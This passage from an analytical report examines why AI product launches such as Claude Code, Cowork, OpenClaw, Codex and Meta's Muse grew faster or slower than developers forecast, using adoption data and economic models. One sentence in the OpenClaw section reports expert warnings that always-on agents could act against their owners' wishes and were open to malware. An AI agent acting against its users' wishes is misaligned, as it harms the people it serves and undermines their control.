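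Anthropic then debated whether to release the tool, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a podcast that interviewed Cherny. One reason to keep it internal was presumably that it would help competitors' engineers as well as Anthropic's own. Cherny argues for products like Claude Code because they let Anthropic see how its models behave in the real world, which laboratory tests can't fully show, according to Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic*.

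The team's expectations were mixed. Cherny told Platformer that they had no idea whether their projects would work, and that nobody had expected Anthropic's coding product to be in a terminal. In *Claude Code*, an early Latent Space interview, he described the tool as less a product than a Unix utility, a small program meant to be combined with others. But the team also expected it to improve without much effort. In an interview excerpted by Versolexis, Cherny says Anthropic builds for the model it will have in six months rather than the current one.

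Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, and adoption was slow. The internal trial had been a good guide to how much engineers would like the tool, but not to how soon outsiders would try it. Anthropic's engineers could learn from colleagues and presumably didn't pay to use it, whereas outside users paid for every token.

Use of Claude Code first rose sharply in May 2025, when Anthropic released the Claude 4 models and made Claude Code generally available, so the timing doesn't show which change mattered more. *How Claude Code is built* (2025) reports that use grew more than tenfold over the next three months and revenue reached an annual rate of over $500 million. That rate passed $1 billion in November and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to the investment site inter.capital. *Inside Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code was by then producing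 4% of public commits (saved changes to code that anyone can inspect).

Anthropic's revenue rose from an annual rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) attributes most of the increase to business customers and Claude Code. Station F reports that the growth surprised the tool's creators.

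### Claude Cowork

Some people were using Claude Code for tasks unrelated to programming. One such task was controlling an oven, according to the newsletter writer Zieminski. These uses gave Anthropic better evidence of demand than OpenAI had before ChatGPT, because if people would learn to use a terminal for such tasks, many more would probably try them without one. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Code's name and coding interface had put off non-developers.

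Anthropic built Cowork in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code itself, according to VentureBeat, and released it on January 12, 2026. Claude can read, edit and create files in a folder that users choose on their computer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Cowork is a more accessible version of Claude Code* (2026). One of Anthropic's examples was turning screenshots of receipts into an expense spreadsheet. Cowork had the same architecture as Claude Code but replaced the terminal with a graphical interface, according to Developments Today's *Claude Code Without the Code*. Zieminski adds that Anthropic also simplified the setup of the sandbox, the closed-off space where the agent works.

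Anthropic first offered Cowork only to subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* that Cowork could threaten dozens of startups. Four days after the launch, Anthropic opened it to $20-a-month subscribers.

Anthropic took almost a year to go from a terminal tool for programmers to a version for everyone else, although the final step took less than two weeks. Part of the delay was deliberate. Fortune (2026), which interviewed Cherny later that month, reported that Anthropic planned to test such products with technical customers before offering them more widely.

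Anthropic hasn't published a user count for Cowork. It wrote in its IPO prospectus that Cowork's adoption had outpaced Claude Code's at the same point after launch (reported in Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Companies face legal penalties for misleading investors in a prospectus, so the claim is probably accurate. But the comparison favors Cowork, because Claude Code's first months were slow and Anthropic had better models and far more customers by 2026.

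When Anthropic brought Cowork to phones and the web in July 2026, it reported that most users weren't software developers (Park, 2026, *Claude Cowork Comes to Mobile and Web*). They mainly did research, drafted documents and organized data. In September, Anthropic began merging Cowork with its ordinary chatbot for paying subscribers (Anthropic, *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*), so subscribers who had never looked for an agent could start using one in the middle of a conversation.

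### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released an open-source agent called Clawdbot on November 24, 2025, according to *OpenClaw*. He renamed it Moltbot on January 27, 2026, because people might confuse "Clawdbot" with Claude, and renamed it OpenClaw three days later.

OpenClaw worked through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It could run commands on the user's computer, read email and manage a calendar, according to *The story behind the project now known as OpenClaw*. It was always on, so it could keep working while the user did something else. Its software ran on the user's machine, but it could use a model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or another developer to choose its actions.

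Most measures of OpenClaw's growth come from GitHub, the site where Steinberger published the code. Users there can star a project, which works much like bookmarking it. OpenClaw had more than 114,000 stars at two months old, according to Willison, and 145,000 by early February, which Fortune (2026) called a record. Fortune also reported two million visitors in one week. *How One Developer Made AI Agents Go Viral* reports that more people searched Google for OpenClaw than for Claude Code and Codex combined.

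None of these figures measures how many people used OpenClaw. People can star a project without installing it, and many of the visitors and searchers may only have been curious. Some of the curiosity was about Moltbook, a social network where OpenClaw agents posted manifestos and discussed consciousness. The surge in attention was real, but far fewer people may have given OpenClaw regular access to their email.

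Willison was impressed by the agent's adoption partly because it was hard to set up. Its appeal therefore can't have come from easy setup, but once it was running, sending it a task was as easy as texting a friend. It also had wider permissions than most companies gave their agents. Experts warned that such agents made too many errors, could act against their owners' wishes and were vulnerable to malware. A hobbyist could publish the code and let users decide whether to accept those risks, but an established company would have had to address them before launching a similar product.

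OpenClaw shows that someone other than a model's developer can cause a surge. Jasper had done something similar on a smaller scale in 2022 with writing software built on OpenAI's models and sold mostly to marketers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already released the models OpenClaw used, and none of them designed the product or chose its launch date. A forecast based on their own launch plans would have missed the surge, and a promise to assess each new model before release would not have applied.

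The model developers still had some control, because they could change their prices or refuse to serve OpenClaw's users. But one company alone would have had limited effect, since users could switch to a competitor's model. The companies also had reason to welcome the extra business and copy the idea. In February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and handing OpenClaw to an independent foundation. By July, Google had launched Gemini Spark, an always-on assistant that takes instructions through Gmail.

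### Codex and ChatGPT Work

OpenAI released Codex in April 2025, two months after Claude Code, but gave it far less attention than ChatGPT. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026) blames its slow start on poor support for Windows and on models that developers considered worse than Claude for large coding projects. Codex had only about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026. OpenAI then improved the models and the packaging together:

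| Date in 2026 | Weekly users | Main changes since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| January | about 600,000 | |
| Spring | 3 million | GPT-5.3 Codex model and a desktop app |
| Early June | over 5 million | GPT-5.5 model, computer use |
| July 12 | 6 million | GPT-5.6 model, ChatGPT Work, Codex moved into the ChatGPT desktop app |
| July 21 | over 10 million | ChatGPT Work opened to more subscribers, looser usage limits |
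| End of September | over 35 million | |

The June figure comes from OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). About 20% of Codex users that month were knowledge workers rather than developers, and this group was growing more than three times as fast as the developer group.

ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched on July 9, splits an assignment into steps and can spend hours making spreadsheets, slides and documents. 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that within 48 hours of the launch, traffic was about double its previous peak. OpenAI had several problems expanding capacity, and engineers changed how the models ran so that the same chips could handle more work. OpenAI had evidently underestimated the initial demand, as it had with ChatGPT.

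Hours after OpenAI announced that it had passed seven million users, Anthropic extended a promotional price and raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%. As in the Chinese price war of 2024, one company's launch had made a competitor's product cheaper.

The July user figures are hard to interpret. From then on, OpenAI counted Codex and ChatGPT Work together, and at first it didn't define an active user, as 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) points out. Some of the new users may have been regular ChatGPT users who tried a new button. OpenAI was also loosening usage limits, suspending the five-hour limits on several paid plans and giving users a fresh allowance at several of the milestones.

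A weekly count would also have risen for seven days even if the same number of new people had tried ChatGPT Work each day, because someone who tried it on Thursday still counted the following Wednesday. This makes a gain of a million users a day look more impressive than it was. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) notes that the figures don't show how many people came back after the novelty wore off.

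By the end of September, the combined total had passed 35 million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), so the rise reflected more than a week of curiosity. But ChatGPT as a whole had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, about 34 times as many.

User counts also don't measure how much work people hand over. Johnston and colleagues estimated how long an experienced person would need for each request to Codex. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task estimated at more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. For safety purposes, an agent user is therefore hard to compare with a chatbot user, who reads each answer before acting on it.

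### Better models or better packaging

OpenAI changed both the model and the packaging in its July 9 launch, so their effects can't be separated. Other cases come closer to changing only one of them.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the clearest case of one model used in two kinds of product. It finished lines of code when used for autocomplete, but could carry out whole tasks in Cherny's terminal tool. Half of Anthropic's engineers were using the tool within days, though they were unusually receptive. Its slow start outside the company suggests that putting the model in a different product wasn't enough to convince most programmers.

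Cowork is a better test with ordinary users. It used the same underlying technology as Claude Code, but most of its users weren't developers. The new interface and name evidently reached people Claude Code had not reached. In the Bass model, Cowork raised M, the number of people who could ever adopt, but it is impossible to tell by how much without a user count.

OpenAI's staff had both a chatbot and an agent, presumably with access to the latest models in each. By June 2026, 98% of them used Codex agents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*). Johnston and colleagues found that Codex had largely replaced ChatGPT for work inside the company, even though it began as a tool for programmers. The median employee in a legal role was generating 13 times as much text with the two products as in November 2025. Agents also generate text while planning and checking,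 so this doesn't mean 13 times as much finished work. OpenAI's employees had every encouragement to use its agents, and the study found that adoption elsewhere was lower and more uneven.

The packaging also needed a good enough model. An agent may take dozens of steps, and errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes 20 steps without an error only about 36% of the time, compared with about 82% if it gets each step right 99% of the time. A modest improvement in the model can therefore make an agent useful for the first time, which may be why Claude Code's growth accelerated sharply with the Claude 4 models.

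Anthropic's results later in 2026 also suggest that the model matters. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, and $16.8 billion in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that this was only 45% more than in the second quarter. These figures imply that revenue grew by almost 150% in the second quarter. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period when the practical quality of Anthropic's models slipped relative to its competitors', although he also mentions claims that demand is lower in the summer.

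The slowdown happened even though Anthropic was making its agents easier to use during the same months. But revenue is a poor measure of how many people those changes reached. Rijo reports that business users who don't write code spent less than $75 a month on average, so their numbers could have grown quickly without adding much to Anthropic's revenue.

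## Launches that fell short, and what the cases have in common

Claude Code, Codex and most of the other launches described so far attracted more people than their developers expected. But OpenAI has also overestimated how many people would use some of its releases, mostly features it added to ChatGPT after the chatbot had become popular.

### Plugins, GPTs and Instant Checkout

In 2023, OpenAI introduced plugins, which let ChatGPT use other companies' services, such as flight search. Users had to choose each plugin and switch it on. Later that year, OpenAI introduced GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users could customize with instructions and files and then share. Altman told Stratechery in October 2025 that plugins "didn't work" but that GPTs "actually did work." He said GPTs got a surprising amount of use, mainly inside companies or from people who had made one for their own tasks. He gave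 no figures for either. OpenAI had opened a store where people could offer GPTs to the public, so it seems to have misjudged who would use them.

Instant Checkout, a more ambitious addition, let users buy a product ChatGPT recommended without leaving the chat, by tapping "Buy" and confirming their address and payment details. ChatGPT passed the order to the merchant, who took the payment, delivered the goods and paid OpenAI a small fee. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) announced on September 29 that Americans could now buy from Etsy sellers, one item at a time. Over a million merchants on Shopify, which runs online stores for other companies, were "coming soon."

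The following week, Ben Thompson pointed out to Altman that some social networks had abandoned similar features because fewer people completed their purchases there than on the sellers' own sites. Altman didn't know why the networks had given up. He thought buying in the chat was better for everyone, but admitted that "maybe we will learn some lesson that everybody else learned."

Five months later, hardly any merchants had joined. Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, said on March 3, 2026 that only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* cites a figure from Shopify closer to 30. According to TechRound, Finkelstein said merchants were waiting for the AI companies to let them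 in, and predicted that thousands more would be selling this way within a couple of weeks. The same week, news came out that OpenAI was withdrawing the feature.

With so few merchants taking part, these numbers are weak evidence of whether shoppers wanted Instant Checkout. Walmart provided a better test, offering about 200,000 products through the feature from November 2025, according to Search Engine Land. Shoppers who could buy inside ChatGPT made purchases only a third as often as those who clicked through to Walmart's website, as Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) also reported. However, the shoppers who clicked through may already have been more determined to buy, and the one-item limit probably put off some people using Instant Checkout.

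OpenAI's explanation, in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), was that the first version of Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough. The company let merchants go back to their own checkouts and concentrated on helping people find products. Walmart replaced Instant Checkout with an app inside ChatGPT where customers can use their Walmart accounts and loyalty benefits. Instant Checkout had removed a shopping step that gave customers things they wanted.

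OpenAI tried again in November 2026 with a payment service for its agents (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). This time it started with only American Pro subscribers, and said it wanted to learn from them first.

### A billion weekly users

OpenAI also hoped that ChatGPT would have a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but it was still just short of that seven months later, according to The Information. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI announced that it had passed a billion active users, up from 900 million a week in late February, CTV News reported. Altman had earlier given a figure of 800 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). ChatGPT therefore probably ended 2025 with 800 to 900 million weekly users, or 80% to 90% of the target.

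The miss is larger if measured by growth. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users in February 2025, so it needed 600 million more to reach one billion, and it gained 400 to 500 million. However, a company may deliberately set a target that it has only an even chance of reaching, so a target is not quite a forecast. Altman was optimistic that spring, though. In April, he suggested that the number of users had doubled in a few weeks, according to Fortune (2025).

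American media blamed stronger competition for the delay. From late February to the end of July 2026, ChatGPT gained only about 20 million weekly users a month. It then gained about 200 million in two months and passed 1.2 billion by the end of September. OpenAI made text chats unlimited for free users in August, which may have helped, but many students also returned to school in those months. In mid-November, OpenAI was still reporting 1.2 billion.

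### Meta's Muse app

Muse, an AI agent from Meta, looked like a disappointment at first. Meta launched the app in the United States on September 8, 2026, and people downloaded it only 730,000 times in its first five days. Threads, the social network Meta launched in 2023, had 100 million sign-ups in its first five days, but it opened in about 100 countries at once and let people join with an existing Instagram account.

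Muse reached first place in the US App Store within two weeks. Duprey (2026), in *The 1 Reason Why Meta's Muse Is No. 1 AI App*, attributes this to distribution, since Meta can promote a new product to the 3.6 billion people who open one of its apps each day. He notes that Muse was less capable than the leading models from other companies. Muse also accounted for an estimated 23% of Meta's American advertising spending in September and 39% in the first part of October, according to 男子ハック's *MetaのAIアプリ「Muse」、米国1000万ダウンロードを40日で突破* (2026).

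Downloads sped up as advertising increased. Muse had 10.2 million American downloads in its first 40 days, a pace that only 11 other apps had matched, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). ChatGPT's app had 3.7 million over its own first 40 days, though many people were already using ChatGPT on the web when the app came out.

Advertising can persuade people to download an app, but it does less to keep them using it. Around the start of October, more than 3 million people were giving Muse at least one instruction a week, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Among new American users, 30% were still using Muse after seven days, compared with an average of 19% for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. By December 4, Muse's rate had risen to 45%, slightly above Facebook's 43%, according to 金融界's *机构：过去30天Muse全球日均下载量接近翻倍，全球覆盖超7亿用户*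 (2026). Sora had kept only 2% of its users for a week.

That headline's figure of more than 700 million users is Morgan Stanley's estimate of how many people are online in the eight countries where Muse is available. In the Bass model, it is an upper limit on M, the number of people who could ever adopt Muse. It doesn't measure how many people have adopted it.

Muse would have counted as a launch that fell short after its first week, but three months later it looks like a success. We don't know what Meta expected, so we can't tell which of these results surprised the company.

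### Comparing the cases

The table leaves out DeepSeek's 2024 price cut, because the surprise there was how competitors reacted, not how many people used the model.

| Case | Available before | What changed | Developer's forecast | Outcome | Did use last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, 1993 | The web and several browsers | Mosaic showed pictures in the page and was easier to install | None known | Sites rose from 130 to 623 in six months | Yes |
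| AOL, 1996 | Same service, charged by the hour | Flat monthly price | 50% more hours online | About 170% more | Yes |
| Jio, 2016 | Rivals' paid mobile data | New network, free at first | Room for 100 million users | 50 million in 83 days | Yes |
| Plugins, 2023 | ChatGPT | Other companies' services in the chat | None known | "Didn't work" | No |
| GPTs, 2023 | ChatGPT | Customized versions | None known | Used mostly in private | Yes, for some |
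| ChatGPT, 2022 | GPT-3.5 through an API | Free chat page, dialogue training | At most 100,000 users in a week | Over 1 million in five days | Yes |
| DeepSeek app, 2025 | Similar reasoning models for subscribers | Free R1 with visible reasoning | None known | First in the US App Store after 16 days | Partly |
| ChatGPT images, 2025 | DALL-E in ChatGPT | Better model, looser rules | Too low, but no figure | 130 million users in a week | Unclear |
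| Perplexity in India, 2025 | Same product at full price | Free year | None known | First in Apple's Indian store in a day | Unclear |
| Sora app, 2025 | AI video for subscribers | Better model, free social app | A hit | 1 million downloads in under five days | No |
| Instant Checkout, 2025 | Retailers' own websites | Buying inside the chat | Over a million Shopify merchants "soon" | About 12 to 30 after five months | No |
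| Claude Code, 2025 | Claude in chat and autocomplete | Agent in a terminal | Mixed | Slow start, then tenfold growth in three months | Yes |
| OpenClaw, 2025 to 2026 | Several companies' models | Agent in messaging apps | None known | 114,000 GitHub stars in two months | Unclear |
| Claude Cowork, 2026 | Claude Code | Graphical interface | None known | Faster adoption than Claude Code | Probably |
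| Codex and ChatGPT Work, 2026 | Codex for programmers | Better models, wider access | Too low, but no figure | From 6 million to over 10 million weekly users in nine days | Yes, so far |
| ChatGPT's 2025 target | ChatGPT | Regular updates | 1 billion weekly users by December | 800 to 900 million | Yes |
| Muse, 2026 | Meta's existing assistant | New agent app, heavy advertising | None known | 10.2 million US downloads in 40 days | Yes, so far |

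Only six forecasts from these cases have both a number and a date, which are needed for a meaningful ratio of result to forecast. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too low.

| Forecast | Expected | Actual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, hours online in January 1997 | 69 million | 125 million | 1.8 |
| AOL, new members in late 1996 | 800,000 | 1.24 million | 1.6 |
| ChatGPT, users in the first week (highest bet) | 100,000 | over 1 million | over 10 |
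| OpenAI, revenue in 2023 | $200 million | $700 million from ChatGPT alone | at least 3.5 |
| OpenAI, revenue in 2024 | $1 billion | $3.7 billion | 3.7 |
| ChatGPT, weekly users at the end of 2025 | 1 billion | 800 to 900 million | 0.8 to 0.9 |

OpenAI said a million merchants were coming "soon" but gave no date. Jio's network capacity was not a prediction of how many customers it would have in three months.

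The six ratios don't show that developers usually guess too low, even though five are above 1. All six come from two companies, and four depend on how popular ChatGPT turned out to be. People also retell badly wrong forecasts far more often than they report launches that went as planned. The largest error was for a new product and the smallest was for one with three years of user counts, as expected, but six ratios are too few to establish a pattern.

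### What recurs

Most of the products that grew quickly let people start without paying, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek's app, Sora and, through an offer in India, Perplexity. AOL members paid a monthly fee, but an extra hour online cost them nothing. The main exceptions, Claude Code and Cowork, grew quickly even though users had to pay, probably because many of them could use the product to do their jobs.

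Most of these products also needed little or no set-up. Someone who wanted a Ghibli portrait only had to upload a photo to a chatbot they may already have used. Plugins required more effort. OpenClaw, which was hard to install, is an exception if its many stars on GitHub reflect real use.

Several products gave people something to show others, such as ChatGPT's answers and pictures or Sora's videos. A purchase through Instant Checkout gives nobody a reason to post a screenshot. However, AOL and Jio grew without giving people something to show, so it isn't necessary when the price is attractive enough.

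These features seem to help a launch start quickly, but they do not keep people using the product. Sora had all three, at least for people with an invitation, and almost everyone stopped using it within a week. Instant Checkout was free for shoppers, and ChatGPT subscribers could pay with the card OpenAI already had on file, yet it never caught on. Many free, simple apps with shareable results have failed without anyone writing about them. Estimating how much each feature raises the chance of success would require a list of those failures too.

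The cases differ most in how much the technology improved. AOL's flat rate and Perplexity's free year only offered existing products on new terms. Cowork put a new interface on the technology behind Claude Code. ChatGPT's image generator, by contrast, was clearly better than DALL-E.

### Gradual progress past a threshold

This difference allows another explanation of adoption jumps, in which the interface and the price matter less. An assistant that makes slightly too many mistakes is not worth using, because checking its work takes longer than doing the work yourself. If it gets a little better each month, it eventually becomes worth using, possibly for many people at about the same time. Use would then jump even though capability had improved steadily.

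Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, give a mathematical version of this idea. In their theory, a worker has a limited amount of time or attention, and supervising an AI tool uses up some of it. The worker starts using the tool if:

χ cos φ > ϱ

Here χ (chi) is the tool's capability, the amount of work it produces per unit of supervision time, and ϱ (rho) is the value of what the worker could produce in that time without the tool. The angle φ (phi) measures how far the tool's mix of tasks is from the tasks where the worker most needs help. If they match exactly, φ is zero and cos φ is 1, so the tool only has to beat the worker's own output. At 60 degrees, cos φ is 0.5, and the tool has to be twice as capable.

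Rearranging the formula gives the largest angle at which the worker would use a tool, arccos(ϱ/χ). This angle is zero when χ equals ϱ, 8 degrees when χ is 1% higher than ϱ, 11 degrees when it is 2% higher, and 60 degrees when it is twice as high. The first small improvement therefore widens the range of useful tools much more than later ones of the same size. Koren and colleagues suggest that this could help explain sudden adoption when a technology goes from "not quite good enough" to "just good enough."

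However, the angle is a misleading guide to how many tools become useful. If a job has only two kinds of task, and possible tools are spread evenly over every mix of tasks, the number of useful tools rises in proportion to the angle. With three kinds of task, the number starts at zero and rises roughly in proportion to the extra capability, so there is no initial burst. With more than three, it rises slowly at first and then faster. Most jobs involve many kinds of task, but a burst is more likely if developers design most of their tools for the tasks where people need help most.

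A simpler reason adoption can also jump is that many people need a similar level of capability before they will use a tool. Suppose 100 million people would use a tool once its capability passed their personal threshold, and these thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 110 and a standard deviation of 5. At a capability of 100, about 2.3 million people would use the tool. At 105, about 16 million would. This 5% improvement would multiply the number of users by about seven, whereas the same improvement from 80 to 84 would attract almost nobody.

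### Which cases fit

Koren and colleagues define capability more broadly than performance on a test. If a new interface halves the time people spend supervising a tool, it doubles χ, even if the AI model is the same. The theory therefore supports the view that either a better interface or a better model can cause a jump. It leaves out price, because the worker has a budget of time or attention rather than money.

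Claude Code is the best example of a better model making a tool worth using. It took off with the Claude 4 models, but its general release came in the same month, so the two effects are hard to separate. Codex's growth in 2026 is another example with the same problem, because OpenAI kept improving the packaging along with the models.

ChatGPT's image generator also partly fits the theory. The chat window stayed the same, and the pictures were suddenly good enough to share. However, looser rules and free access probably contributed too. The theory is also about people trying to produce more at work, but most people who turned family photos into cartoons were presumably doing it for fun.

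Developers had been able to use GPT-3.5 for almost a year before ChatGPT launched, and none of their products had reached the general public on ChatGPT's scale. ChatGPT's launch therefore fits the pattern only if an easier interface counts as greater capability. The same is true of Mosaic and Cowork, which were better interfaces to something that already worked.

Price complicates the DeepSeek case. R1 was about as good as a model that ChatGPT subscribers already had, so the main threshold it passed was being free to use. Perplexity's offer in India shows the effect of price even more clearly. AOL's surge doesn't fit the theory either. Under the theory, the number of users should jump before use per person does, because people whose threshold has only just been passed use a tool very little. But at AOL, hours per member rose much more than the number of members.

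The theory helps more with Instant Checkout. Koren and colleagues show that each tool a worker adopts raises the threshold for the next one, which has to improve on what the worker can already do. Shoppers already had websites that remembered their details and let them buy several things at once, so an easy way to buy one item was not enough. This also explains why OpenAI's staff, who had been using GPT-4 for months, were unimpressed by ChatGPT.

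It could also explain why, by early 2025, smarter models no longer increased ChatGPT's use as they once had, since ChatGPT had probably already passed most people's thresholds.

None of these cases shows a better model causing a jump by itself, because each time the developer also changed access, rules or packaging within a few weeks. AOL and Perplexity are stronger evidence that jumps can happen without a better model.

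## Why developers misjudge demand

A wrong forecast can come from bad judgment or bad luck. AOL could have learned from a short trial how long its members would stay online without a limit. But nobody could have known in November 2022 which of ChatGPT's answers people would post on Twitter, or who would see them.

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, express this difference as an equation:

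S = f(q) + ε

S is a product's success, and q is everything about its quality and appeal that affects its chances. The function f(q) is the average success of products with that q, and ε is luck. A forecaster who knew f(q) exactly would still be wrong by ε. R², the share of the variation in success that such a forecaster could explain, is 1 if luck plays no part and 0 if luck decides everything. Better tests and judgment can bring a developer's forecast closer to f(q), but they can't reduce ε.

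### What insiders already know

A developer's staff know what their model can do and how to get it to do it. To predict how the public will react, they have to imagine not knowing these things, which people are bad at. *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) measures how much trouble people have with this.

They had 51 students at the Wharton business school read reports on eight real companies and predict each company's 1980 earnings per share. Other students then read the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in, and estimated what the first group had predicted on average. These informed students should have ignored the actual earnings, because the first group had never seen them. Their bias is:

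w = (estimate − first group's prediction) / (actual earnings − first group's prediction)

Suppose the first group predicted $2.00 and the company actually earned $3.00. An informed student who guesses that the group predicted $2.00 has a w of 0, and one who guesses $2.40 has a w of 0.4. A student with a w of 1 would guess $3.00, as if the first group had known the actual earnings too.

The 32 informed students who worked alone, all from the University of Chicago, leaned toward the actual earnings even though they earned a dollar for each estimate within 10% of the right answer. Thirteen of them learned the right answer after each estimate but did no better than the others. Only trading helped. Two groups of nine informed students bought and sold assets that paid out the first group's average prediction, and their estimates were about half as biased. The improvement was statistically significant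 for only three of the eight companies.

The psychologist Elizabeth Newton found a similar bias with music. She asked people to tap out the rhythm of a well-known song and predict whether a listener would recognize it. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads, and they greatly overestimated how often listeners would name it.

The curse of knowledge can make an AI developer's forecast too low or too high. Staff who assume the public already knows what language models can do will expect little excitement about a chat page, as OpenAI's staff did in 2022. Staff who assume newcomers will know which plugin to switch on, and why, will expect too many people to use plugins. Both cases fit this explanation, but testing it would require staff estimates, made before launch, of how many people had used a language model or could write a good request for one.

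The bias also makes it harder to learn from a bad forecast, because a company that remembers its forecasts as better than they were has little reason to change how it makes them. Camerer and colleagues point out that people who know an outcome tend to exaggerate how much they knew beforehand. Conversable Economist's *The Curse of Knowledge* (2021) observes that historians often stress that a war or an election could have gone the other way, but once people know the result, they can easily explain why it was bound to happen. Steve Case's 2025 remark that AOL's growth was "no surprise" may be an example.

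### The stronger model in the laboratory

Altman instead attributed his staff's low expectations of ChatGPT to their months of using GPT-4, after which GPT-3.5 no longer impressed them. Even if they knew how little the public had seen, they could still have found it hard to get excited on the public's behalf.

The image generator may be another example, since employees had more than ten months to get used to it before its release. But there is no direct evidence that they did, and a forecast based on OpenAI's DALL-E figures would have been low anyway.

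Staff don't always undervalue what they are about to release. Sora's team had the company's newest video model and correctly expected a popular launch. That fits Altman's explanation, since they were not comparing Sora with something better. A much better test would be to compare the ChatGPT bets of employees who had used GPT-4 with those of employees who hadn't. If Altman is right, a company could improve its forecasts simply by asking people who have never seen its unreleased models.

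### Too few testers, and the wrong ones

About five of ChatGPT's 50 testers used it every day. Even if OpenAI had picked those 50 at random from the whole population, the true share of daily users could plausibly have been from 3% to 22%. Among 100 million people, that would mean between 3 million and 22 million daily users.

A larger trial narrows this range but doesn't help if the testers are unlike the public. Friends of OpenAI's staff probably knew more about AI than most people and may have judged the product more kindly. They had also agreed to try it, so the trial could not measure how many people would open the page.

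Trials before release can lead developers to overestimate or underestimate demand. Claude Code's and Sora's testers could share the product with colleagues, which probably made those trials too encouraging, whereas ChatGPT's testers had no other users to copy.

A developer can correct some of this by recruiting strangers, charging them the real price and letting them invite friends. The cases don't show how much this would improve a forecast, because none of these AI developers published such a trial alongside its prediction. Jio's trial comes closest, but it measured how much data each person used, not how many people would join.

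### Benchmarks and a newcomer's first attempts

Benchmarks usually measure the share of carefully prepared questions a model answers correctly. They don't measure how long a beginner takes to get a useful answer, or whether the beginner can tell a good answer from a bad one.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why average scores can be a poor guide to adoption. Models tend to be excellent at some tasks and confidently wrong at others that look almost the same. Gans compares a model's knowledge to a bridge, where the pylons are the tasks it can do reliably and the longer planks between them sag more.

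Suppose a bridge's spans alternate between 2 meters and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. A user who considers anything over 6 meters unsafe would be right to stay off the bridge, even though its average span is below that limit.

In the full model, tasks lie along a line and the model knows the answers at random points on it. If a task lies at x, between known points a and b, the model's expected squared error is:

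(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at either end of a gap and largest in the middle. Its average over a gap is one-sixth of the gap's length. If there are λ known points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ, but the average gap that a random task falls into is 2/λ, because long gaps take up more of the line. A user's average error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) that a test giving every gap equal weight would measure.

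A user who can't see the gaps in the AI's knowledge should adopt the tool only if 1/(3λ) is below the error they can tolerate. If an interface shows the gaps, the same user can rely on the AI for safe tasks and skip the rest, so the tool becomes worth having even at a λ too low for someone using it blindly. In this model, a new interface can therefore cause a jump in adoption without any change in what the AI knows.

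The factor of two depends on how the test weights the gaps. A benchmark would avoid this error if it sampled tasks in the same proportions as real users do. It still would not measure whether people could find the reliable parts, and Gans argues that learning where they are by experience can be slow. A developer's staff have already learned this, so they may not notice how often newcomers run into the gaps.

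ChatGPT's launch fits this account reasonably well. People could try a question for free, see at once whether the answer was good, and copy requests that had worked for others. DeepSeek's visible chain of thought may also have helped people spot mistakes. But Gans offers a theory and no new data, and neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek has published evidence that its users became better at judging when to trust the model. A developer could collect such evidence by giving beginners a mix of tasks and recording which ones they chose to give the model.

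### What happens at a price of zero

Kristina Shampanier, Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely tested the effect of a zero price in *Zero as a Special Price* (2007). They offered passers-by a choice between a Lindt truffle for 15 cents and a Hershey's Kiss, a plainer chocolate, for 1 cent. About 73% of buyers chose the truffle. When the researchers lowered both prices by a cent, so that the Kiss was free, 69% took the Kiss. The truffle still cost 14 cents more than the Kiss, so people weighing only the difference in quality against the difference in price had no reason to switch.

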